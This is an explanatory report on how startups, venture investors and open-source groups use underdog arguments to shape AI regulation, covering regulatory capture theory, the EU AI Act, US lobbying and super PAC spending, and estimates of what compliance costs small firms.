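# How startups and open-source advocates shape AI regulation by presenting themselves as underdogs

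## What is the underdog argument against AI safety rules?

Startups, venture investors and open-source developers often oppose rules on artificial intelligence by arguing that the rules protect large companies from small ones. In July 2026, press reports suggested that the Trump administration might ban Chinese AI models that anyone can download and run. Nearly 200 US startups, writing through a new trade group called the Little Tech Association, asked the administration to use targeted safeguards instead. They warned that a broad ban would put out of business hundreds of young companies that build on cheap Chinese models, and would leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers. "It's great for Anthropic," said Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

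Officials had presented the matter as one of security and stolen technology. The startups replied that a ban would do little for security, and they also pointed to who would profit from it. The second argument is an example of underdog framing, which presents a policy dispute as small challengers against powerful incumbents, so that a rule looks like help for the powerful. The claim to examine is that this framing wins small firms and open projects lighter rules than they would otherwise get.

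### Firms, models and thresholds

An incumbent is a company already established in a market, which in AI mainly means the largest model developers and technology firms. In the United States, startups as a political interest are called Little Tech. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), founders of the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, defined the term in *The Little Tech Agenda* by contrast with "Big Tech incumbents." The term is loose. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, said in an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025) that its investments range from a founder and an engineer to later-stage companies that may have their own legal and policy teams. European law defines company sizes more precisely. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have fewer than 250 staff, small mid-caps are the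 next class up, and both classes also have financial limits.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download, run and modify. "Open-source AI" is a contested and usually stricter term, which may also require an open licence, the code and information about the training data. The difference matters in law because an exemption for "open source" may or may not cover a company that publishes only the weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, and several US laws define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for models that can perform many tasks, and classes the most capable as having systemic risk.

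That figure of 10^26 is a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A revenue threshold is based on a developer's annual revenue, for example $500 million. A compute threshold can miss a strong model made by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laws also distinguish the developer, who builds a system or model, from the deployer, who uses it on others, as a bank does when it screens loan applicants with software it bought. EU law calls the developer a provider.

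A carve-out exempts a class of firms or products from a rule, or lightens the rule for them. The AI Act has one for open-source general-purpose models, but as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains, it lifts only some duties, and none from models with systemic risk. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is part of the same dispute because startups complain that without it they would have to follow fifty sets of state rules.

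### Stigler and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the interests of the industry it is meant to govern. Political scientists had described captured agencies for years before the economist George Stigler proposed a theory of capture in 1971. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that an industry with political power would want rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new competitors who take a share of it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. He noted that the federal board that licensed airlines had not let a single new trunk line start in the three decades since its creation in 1938.

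People who call AI safety rules a moat, meaning something that protects an incumbent from competitors, are drawing on Stigler's argument that established firms use regulation to keep new ones out. But Stigler also argued that small firms have more influence in politics than they would have in an unregulated market, and so get more than their share of the benefits of regulation. When the US government divided up oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. On Stigler's theory, an exemption for startups could therefore be as much a political favour as a licence that keeps startups out.

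Stigler's strong wording has not held up well either. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, observe that businesses have often fought costly rules and lost, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about what happens "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder view, summarised by the blog Conversable Economist (2022), that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. For example, drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established companies bear that cost far more easily than small innovators do. Peltzman's view is more useful for thinking about AI, since it allows a safety rule to be worth having and still be hard on startups.

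### The argument from compliance costs

Perault gave a full statement of this argument in February 2025, in a podcast by Frazier, Perault and Patja (2025), *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda*. He had worked at Meta while its policy team grew from a dozen or two to several hundred people. Some of the startups he now works with have no policy team and no general counsel. Set out as premises and conclusion, the reasoning is roughly this:

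1. A safety rule requires work, such as audits and impact assessments, whose cost does not shrink in proportion to the firm.
2. An incumbent gives that work to lawyers and policy staff, while a startup takes people off its product.
3. So the rule costs a startup more, relative to its size, than it costs an incumbent.
4. Some startups will close, sell themselves or never begin.
5. Therefore the rule strengthens incumbents, whatever its authors intended.

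The argument doesn't assume that anyone has bad motives. The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one, because a cost can fall more heavily on small companies without driving them out of business. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), another Andreessen Horowitz publication, offers the Dodd-Frank banking reform of 2010 as a precedent and counts more than a thousand small community banks that have closed since, but it doesn't estimate how many would have closed anyway.

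The argument also depends on the rule applying to startups, so a size threshold that exempts them would seem to answer it. Perault replies that thresholds are hard to set in AI because computing power and skilled staff are so expensive that a tiny company may raise a lot of money at the outset and look big on paper. His interviewer, the law professor Kevin Frazier, added that a firm near the threshold has a reason not to grow. Perault says his firm wants no handouts for small companies. It wants lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development, mostly by enforcing existing law on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection. But that preference does not follow from unequal costs, because a new rule on use can also require audits, which small deployers would have to pay for.

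### The argument that incumbents invite regulation

Here the motives are the whole point. In 2023 Fortune (2023) reported Marc Andreessen's comparison of AI regulation with Prohibition, which had two sets of supporters: Baptists, who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining America, and bootleggers, who stood to get rich selling it illegally. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, accused large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Early in 2024 Ben Horowitz told Axios that parts of President Biden's executive order on AI were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open-source software. Spelled out, the reasoning goes:

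1. Incumbents profit when fewer rivals can enter their market.
2. Leading AI companies have asked governments for rules, such as a licence for developers.
3. Small rivals, and open-source developers above all, could not meet those rules.
4. Therefore the incumbents want the rules, at least in part, to keep rivals out, and lawmakers who agree to them are doing the incumbents' work.

The underdog argument had some factual basis. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had testified in Congress in May 2023, met dozens of lawmakers and argued for licensing. The Biden order did not go as far as licensing. It required reports from developers above a compute threshold, which Horowitz thought too difficult to enforce, and told a federal agency to study the risks and opportunities of open models and recommend action. Open-source developers feared the rules that might follow.

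Premises 1 to 3 show that incumbents would gain from safety rules, but not that they ask for the rules for that reason. Andreessen's analogy also includes Baptists who sincerely believed alcohol was harmful, and the bootleggers' profits were not evidence of whether the Baptists were right. A lawmaker who accepted every premise in the list would have good reason to be suspicious of a company's draft rules, but would still need to find out whether the danger was real.

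### The argument that open projects cannot comply

Open-source groups in Europe made a narrower complaint. On 26 July 2023, as Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) records, six organisations published a joint paper on the European Parliament's draft rules for "foundation models", large models that others adapt to many tasks. They included the research group EleutherAI, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the code-hosting company GitHub. In a post on the paper, GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat upstream open projects "as if they are commercial products". As an argument:

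1. Legislators wrote the duties with a company in mind, one that has a finished product, permanent staff and control over the machines that train its model.
2. Many open projects are loose groups of volunteers with none of these.
3. Such a group cannot comply, however willing it is.
4. Therefore the rules would push out open projects and leave the field to companies that sell closed models.

EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* goes through the draft Act's duties one at a time. A quality management system needs staff who know both the law and the technology, and a final product to set the standard. Outside auditors cost money. Only the owner of a computing cluster can log the energy and resources that training consumes, and volunteer projects usually train on someone else's cluster. The draft also required developers to keep documentation for ten years,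 but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal existence, so it was unclear who would be responsible for keeping it.

These groups accepted transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment requirements for every foundation model on the market. They wanted the heavier duties to apply only to models in commercial use or above some threshold. Their argument is persuasive for volunteers but much weaker for a large company that publishes its model weights, since such a company has the lawyers, computing power and record-keeping capacity to comply.

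### What supporters of safety rules reply

Supporters of these laws answer that most of the rules reach only the largest developers. A threshold of 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue leaves out the founder and the engineer, and a startup that a rule does not cover has no compliance costs. They add that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how rich its maker is. Opponents concede part of this. McCune writes that California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, "claimed to target only the largest AI models", but maintains that some versions would have affected research labs, individual coders and hobbyists just as much. So the disagreement is largely about the text of particular bills, especially whether duties on a big model pass to the people who build on it.

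They also reply that the argument shields large firms. In November 2024 the chief executive and president of Microsoft, then one of the most valuable companies in the world, signed a joint statement with the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The statement, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), credited open-source models with evening out the power between major institutions and "scrappy upstarts". Two days after the startups' letter of July 2026, Microsoft (2026) and others issued a letter arguing that open-weight models let startups build on advanced AI without "paying frontier-model prices". According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon.

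OpenAI signed later, so the dispute was not simply one of startups against giants. The Next Web had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman told journalists he did not support a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that his company opposed a blanket ban and favoured targeted controls, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Both companies might still have profited from a ban.

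The venture capitalists are not small either. Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had put nearly $50 million into US political action committees, most of it into one that serves the crypto industry. That is a reason to check the firm's claims about startups, but it doesn't refute them, just as Altman's interest in licensing doesn't refute the case for licences.

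### Five tests of the claim

"The underdog argument wins lighter rules" packs together several claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. *Small firms and open-source groups make the argument.* They have to put it to lawmakers before the decision, in letters, testimony or meetings. It also matters whether startups are speaking or whether an investor or a large company is speaking in their name.

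2. *Concessions follow.* Lawmakers must then lighten the rule, by a carve-out, a higher threshold, a delay or a veto. A loud campaign that changes no text fails here.

3. *The argument caused the concessions.* This is the hardest to establish, and Stigler's own evidence is a warning. He found that US states allowed heavier trucks where railroads hauled freight over longer distances, and took this as a sign of railroad influence, since trucks compete less on long hauls. Carrigan and Coglianese describe a duller possibility: those states may simply have had fewer people, so that freight travelled further and heavy trucks endangered fewer lives. In AI policy, rivalry with China, campaign money or a legislator's own wish to spare small firms could each produce the same carve-out without help from underdog framing.

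4. *The winners are small.* An exemption for open-weight models frees a volunteer group, and it may free Meta as well. Counting who asked for a concession does not reveal who uses it.

5. *The concessions follow risk.* Lighter rules for small firms make sense as safety policy if small firms' systems are less dangerous, and lighter rules for open-weight models make sense if publishing the weights adds little danger. The usual measure for a release is marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A carve-out could pass every other test and fail this one, in which case the underdogs would have won something that lawmakers, on safety grounds, should not have given them.

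## Who speaks for small AI companies and open-source developers, and who pays them?

AI startups rarely speak for themselves in Washington. Much of what lawmakers hear about them comes from their investors. Open-source developers have their own volunteer and non-profit groups. Some very large firms that publish model weights or sell the chips that run them argue on the same side as the startups and open-source developers.

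A startup that builds on other people's models wants those models cheap and its fixed costs low. Its investors want that too, but they also need a way to turn their shares into cash, usually through a stock-market listing or a sale to a larger company.

The non-profit groups also receive money from companies. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers, and when it became a non-profit in 2023 its backers included two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, has had Google and Microsoft among its sponsors. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has for years drawn most of its income from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. Groups that take company money can still oppose large AI companies. The Open Source Initiative, for example,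 refuses to call Meta's Llama models open source because Meta's licence restricts who may use them and for what.

Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft have more obvious commercial reasons. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Microsoft also hosts the July 2026 letter defending open weights. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Meta backed the letter too, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. A company can also belong to more than one camp. The French developer Mistral lobbied on the AI Act as a European challenger and soon afterwards took an investment from Microsoft.

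### The Little Tech organisations

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) announced its Little Tech Agenda in July 2024, according to its staff in the firm's 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, said there that the established technology lobbies had done good work, but that nobody spoke specifically for smaller builders. The agenda extends well beyond AI, and the firm's policy staff also work on crypto, defence procurement, drug regulation and financial technology.

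Y Combinator, which gives very young companies money and training in return for shares, focused instead on competition. On 1 April 2025 its head, Garry Tan, told a Senate committee that Apple's control over its devices kept the best generative AI away from its customers. The next day, according to Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*, Y Combinator held a "Little Tech Competition Summit" in Washington. The speakers included Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law. His predecessor, Lina Khan, and the Trump strategist Steve Bannon also spoke.

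The two investors launched the American Innovators Network on the day of the summit, together with the startups Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. Axios reported that the group would register to lobby and work on state and federal policy. Its first director, Vanessa Day, had advised the former Republican House speaker Paul Ryan. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said, "Six or so huge companies can't be the ones dictating policies in Washington." The group's policy platform, *America's Little Tech Imperative*, argues that complex requirements can "suffocate startups" competing with established companies. A year later, the American Innovators Network (2026) announced a new director, Jeremy Kudon, and more than 30 partners.

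The Little Tech Association appeared in July 2026 with its letters on Chinese models. The Next Web listed Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton among the signatories, and called the campaign the first time Silicon Valley's small companies had organised against the industry's giants. The American Innovators Network had made much the same promise fifteen months earlier. The association, which Harry Godfrey directs, wants rules sized so that small teams aren't "crushed by compliance costs built for giants", as quoted in Silicon Florist's *Tired of Big Tech holding all of the power*. Neither group identifies its funders in these announcements.

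### Disagreements within the startup camp

Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz both attack incumbents but disagree on competition law. Lowe spent years at the review site Yelp urging governments to bring antitrust cases against Google, and Tan's complaint about Apple was also about antitrust. Andreessen Horowitz's agenda objects that regulators punish startups by blocking their sale to big companies. David Karpf, a professor of media and public affairs at George Washington University and a critic of the agenda, told Gazetteer SF that this amounts to arguing "for the right for Big Tech to take over Little Tech firms". An investor can want to weaken the incumbents its startups compete with while still wanting them to be rich enough to buy those startups.

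Charles Hudson, who runs the venture firm Precursor Ventures, sees a real split between large and small technology companies. He thinks the giants are less interested in buying startups because of their in-house teams, and that their control over distribution has pushed startups into politics. Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Technology Association, the industry's largest trade group, said in January 2025 that the two sides "agree on everything" outside very narrow areas. His members include the giants, so he has a reason to play down the split. On AI safety bills, though, Andreessen Horowitz and the largest developers often want the same thing, as their election spending shows.

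### Lobbying budgets

Andreessen Horowitz spends far less on federal lobbying than the big platforms. According to The American Bazaar, it spent slightly more than $1.4 million in the first part of 2025. That was just more than the trade association for the whole US venture capital industry spent, and far more than two rival investors, General Catalyst ($500,000) and Sequoia Capital ($120,000).

Meta, by comparison, spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon spent $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic reached $1 million in a quarter for the first time.

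The AI labs have been catching up since. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta again led the large technology firms in the third quarter with $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

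These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, not just AI. Meta's includes privacy and digital taxes, and Andreessen Horowitz's includes crypto and defence. The totals still support Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the giants have more lobbyists, but election money, which US law treats separately, weakens that complaint.

### Leading the Future

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is the lead super PAC in a network that backs Democrats through one arm and Republicans through another. It wants a single federal AI law that overrides state rules. Gage (2026), head of the Higher Ground Institute, writes in the guide *The AI Factions* that one of the network's beliefs is that regulation entrenches incumbents, which is a short form of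 the underdog argument.

Its founders copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which had already received $67 million from Andreessen Horowitz by Gazetteer SF's count. The method is to build a large fund, spend heavily against candidates who favour strict rules, and reward friendly ones in both parties.

Leading the Future (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it raised $50.3 million in 2025, and its next filing adds $25 million for the first quarter of 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal data, counts $80.8 million for the whole network. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. These four people supplied more than nine-tenths of the disclosed total. NOTUS (2026) also named the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway as donors,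 along with Perplexity, an AI search company.

The network claims to have raised more, putting the total for itself and its affiliates at over $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference may be money given to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that runs "grassroots" campaigns against stricter rules and does not have to disclose its donors.

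The money won few contested races. AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries in March 2026 and mostly lost (Brown, 2026). By late June, Fortune (2026) had counted 35 elections in which AI companies had got very little for their spending.

The largest fight was in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

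By Gage's account, the network backed candidates in three competitive races in November and lost all three. One was the general-election race on which it spent the most, $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Most of its winning candidates ran in safe seats, and it finished with more than $20 million unspent. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

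All three losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so their defeats are weak evidence about AI as an issue. The money may still have had an effect, because a fund of this size can make legislators hesitate to sponsor a bill, and nobody can count the bills they decided not to write. But Leading the Future did not exist in 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so it cannot explain either decision.

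### Money on the other side

Supporters of stricter rules have their own network, Public First, whose best-known backer is Anthropic, a leading AI developer. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit parent, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated its donations not go to elections.

Public First Action, the parent group, does not have to name its donors. In June 2026 it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic employees also gave directly to Public First's lead super PAC. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that they contributed almost two-thirds of the $4.91 million it had raised by the end of September, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive,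 Dario Amodei.

Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would benefit its own business. Andreessen Horowitz makes the same charge, calling it regulatory capture. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost. In November, Public First's Democratic candidates won, but most of its Republicans lost.

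Trackers disagree over which side spent more. Gage, using Transformer's data, gives $27.9 million for the camp of venture investors and OpenAI's president, and $44.4 million for its opponents, including committees with teachers' union money. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million for Leading the Future, and $23.3 million for Public First up to October. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and non-profits across both sides.

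### Who is small?

The small firms that appear in public are real, but others often pay for the advocacy, and larger companies frequently stand to gain too.

| Speaker | Small firms or people in its public case | Who pays | Larger companies that could also gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Five people in a garage | The firm itself | OpenAI, Meta |
| Y Combinator | The startups it funds | The firm itself | Rivals of Apple and Google |
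| American Innovators Network | Young companies such as Slingshot AI | Not stated; both investors are partners | Scale AI, Applied Intuition |
| Little Tech Association | Nearly 200 startups | Not stated | Chinese developers such as Alibaba |
| Leading the Future | Firms that regulation would shut out | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | OpenAI |
| July 2026 open-weight letter | Startups that build on open models | Microsoft hosts it | Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta |
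| EleutherAI and similar groups | Volunteer developers | Donors, some of them companies | Any large firm that publishes weights |

The American Innovators Network's 2026 list has 31 entries, but a16z appears twice, once under its own name and once as Speedrun, its programme for new startups. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health product, fits the name Little Tech reasonably well. Scale AI fits less well, because Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

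Andreessen sits on the boards of Meta and Applied Intuition, another partner, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence. His firm has invested in more than 142 AI companies, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

A safety bill with a revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt nearly every startup in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio but cover OpenAI and Meta. When the firm opposes such a bill on behalf of startups, it is also protecting the value of a large developer in which it holds shares. It may sincerely believe that the threshold will be gradually lowered, or that duties on big models will also affect the companies that build on them. But its opposition does not show that startups would bear the cost.

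The Little Tech Association's campaign is easier to read, because its members depend directly on the cheap models that a ban would remove.

### The reply that startups need someone to speak for them

Perault, of Andreessen Horowitz, says on the firm's podcast that he began to notice who was missing from policy meetings when he first read the agenda. People would propose one disclosure requirement after another, and nobody present had to run a five-person company. His best example is the voluntary safety commitments that a handful of large developers negotiated with the White House in 2023. Startups that might later compete with those developers had no part in the talks. Hudson, who has less at stake in the agenda, agrees that small startups lack the resources for politics and that large investors have stepped in for that reason.

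Perault adds that investors have longer-term interests than critics suppose. The firm's funds last ten years, so it would lose money if scams and unsafe products turned the public against AI. McCune could not think of a case in which the firm argued for no regulation at all. He also says the firm is catching up with a decade of spending by the effective altruism movement, whose donors fund much AI safety work. The election figures at most partly support this claim, since by some counts Leading the Future outspent Public First.

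Small AI companies have a strong case for having a spokesman. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a company without a lawyer cannot follow them. A legislator who waits for such a company to testify will hear from Meta instead. But when the interests of startups and their investors diverge, the spokesman could serve either. Investors and founders agree about the cost of an audit, but they may disagree about a merger or about a duty that falls only on the largest developers. A startup that buys from OpenAI might welcome such a duty, while a shareholder in OpenAI would not. The American Innovators Network and the Little Tech Association could make it easier to judge whose interests they serve by publishing who funds them.

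## Do safety rules cost small firms more than large ones?

When a safety rule applies to both small and large firms, it usually costs small firms more relative to their size, because much compliance work costs the same regardless of sales. For example, a rule that costs every firm €300,000 a year would take 15% of revenue from a company with €2 million in sales, but 0.015% from one with €2 billion.

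The €300,000 is a realistic illustration. In 2025 the German AI Association, an industry group, gave the same yearly figure for a company working under European AI standards, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. More than €200,000 of that was for certification and €100,000 for staff.

Small firms may also pay more for each hour of compliance work. California's state economists expected a risk assessment under the state's privacy rules to take 120 hours of in-house work in the first year, which costs $6,768 at their assumed wage of $56.40 an hour. But a firm without compliance staff has to hire a consultant. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calculated in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) that the same assessment costs $17,760 at a market rate of $148 an hour.

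Comparing compliance costs with revenue can exaggerate the burden on AI startups, many of which have raised far more money than they have earned. A company with €2 million in sales and €30 million in the bank can pay €300,000 for compliance without closing, though it will hire two or three fewer engineers.

### Estimates for the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school. Their providers need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. Most of the cost figures in circulation come from one study of the draft law that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners did for the European Commission in 2020.

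The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), used that study to produce cost estimates that made headlines. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* estimated that a small or medium-sized firm with one high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. The center also applied the study's figure of 17% in extra costs to all spending on AI.

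CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) is the study team's irritated reply. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were a tenth of all systems, and only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The center had probably added the top of that range to the first year's maintenance.

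The mistake spread further than the correction. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that a quality management system costs "at least" €400,000, although that figure was a maximum. He calculated that this would cut the profit of a firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin by 40%. On CEPS's figures, the firm would lose between 26% and 40% of its profit in the first year, but about 7% in each later year. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats both the 17% and the €400,000 figures.

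The Commission's own assessment erred the other way by leaving out the cost of a quality management system. Its staff reasoned that most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is more plausible for a maker of medical devices than for a software company in its second year, so the assessment leaves out the cost for the firms where it is largest. However, the Commission also concluded that the Act would not affect most small firms because they make nothing high-risk, according to Ireland’s Department of Enterprise's *AI Act*.

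The duties on general-purpose models look quite different. In December 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the toughest version then under negotiation. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* assumes five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was about €824,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34% of an investment of €61 million. At 10^26 operations it was €1.4 million, or 0.07% of €2 billion. The smaller project's share is still nineteen times larger, but a project with €61 million to spend is much bigger than a two-person startup.

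The percentages depend heavily on which development costs are counted. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips, which developers can reuse, and a labour bill of €41 million based on half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs. Without that labour bill, the share at 10^24 rises from 1.34% to just over 4%. It would be even higher for a lean laboratory that rented its chips.

The European Commission expects its package of lighter digital rules to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (*Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025). The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the estimates behind the package simplistic and one-sided.

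### Estimates for US frontier laws

New York's RAISE Act regulates frontier AI models. Before the legislature passed it in June 2025, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours of work it would require of one frontier developer. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

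Rinehart offered this as evidence of a heavy burden. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists assume for a lawyer, the highest estimate comes to about $283,000. That is less than 0.06% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the final law treats a developer as large. The governor signed the last amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the hour estimates are also for an earlier version of the law.

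An obvious weakness of Rinehart's method is that chatbots can give very different estimates. He had earlier told three of them to act as compliance officers under a proposed federal reporting rule for frontier developers, and they estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. The official figure was also rough. The Commerce Department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, but there could be anywhere from none to 15 of them. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. Trade associations objected that this was far too low. He also cites a federal audit of 200 official paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

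### What happened under the GDPR

The estimates for AI laws are forecasts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of Europeans' personal data since May 2018, provides better evidence because it has been in force long enough to study.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. They loaded each site as if from France and recorded which outside companies supplied its advertising, audience measurement and other technology. One week after the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR, websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep large suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

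Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration remained 6.3% higher. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have become less cautious. Small suppliers lost business because websites dropped them, perhaps after their lawyers judged Google a safer choice. This mechanism differs from the one in the €300,000 example.

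The effect on phone apps was much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. In the paper's model, developers launch an app only if they expect its revenue to exceed a fixed development cost. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced the revenue, since developers needed consent to use data for targeted advertising.

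The apps that disappeared after the GDPR took effect were mostly marginal, with a combined market share of about 3.3%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022). The loss of new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which app will succeed. Fewer apps launched after the law, and those that did included about 40% fewer eventual hits. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law and one in eleven had shelved a finished one. The study's weakness is that it had few unaffected apps for comparison, since the GDPR applies to any app with European users, wherever its developer is.

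Investors also became more cautious. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere. It found that after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European ventures received fewer deals and less money than those elsewhere, with the strongest effect on newer firms, data businesses and consumer businesses. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* puts the relative fall at 36%. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), used deals from 2014 to 2019, and ITIF (2025) summarises the result as a 13% fall in American venture investment in the EU. These are relative measures over a short period, so some of the money may have moved to other countries or been invested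 later.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, estimates that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive for European firms but raised their total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a minor expense for most of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 review of this literature, concludes that the effect is modest but its direction is robust, with small firms bearing the cost and large ones gaining from the resulting market concentration.

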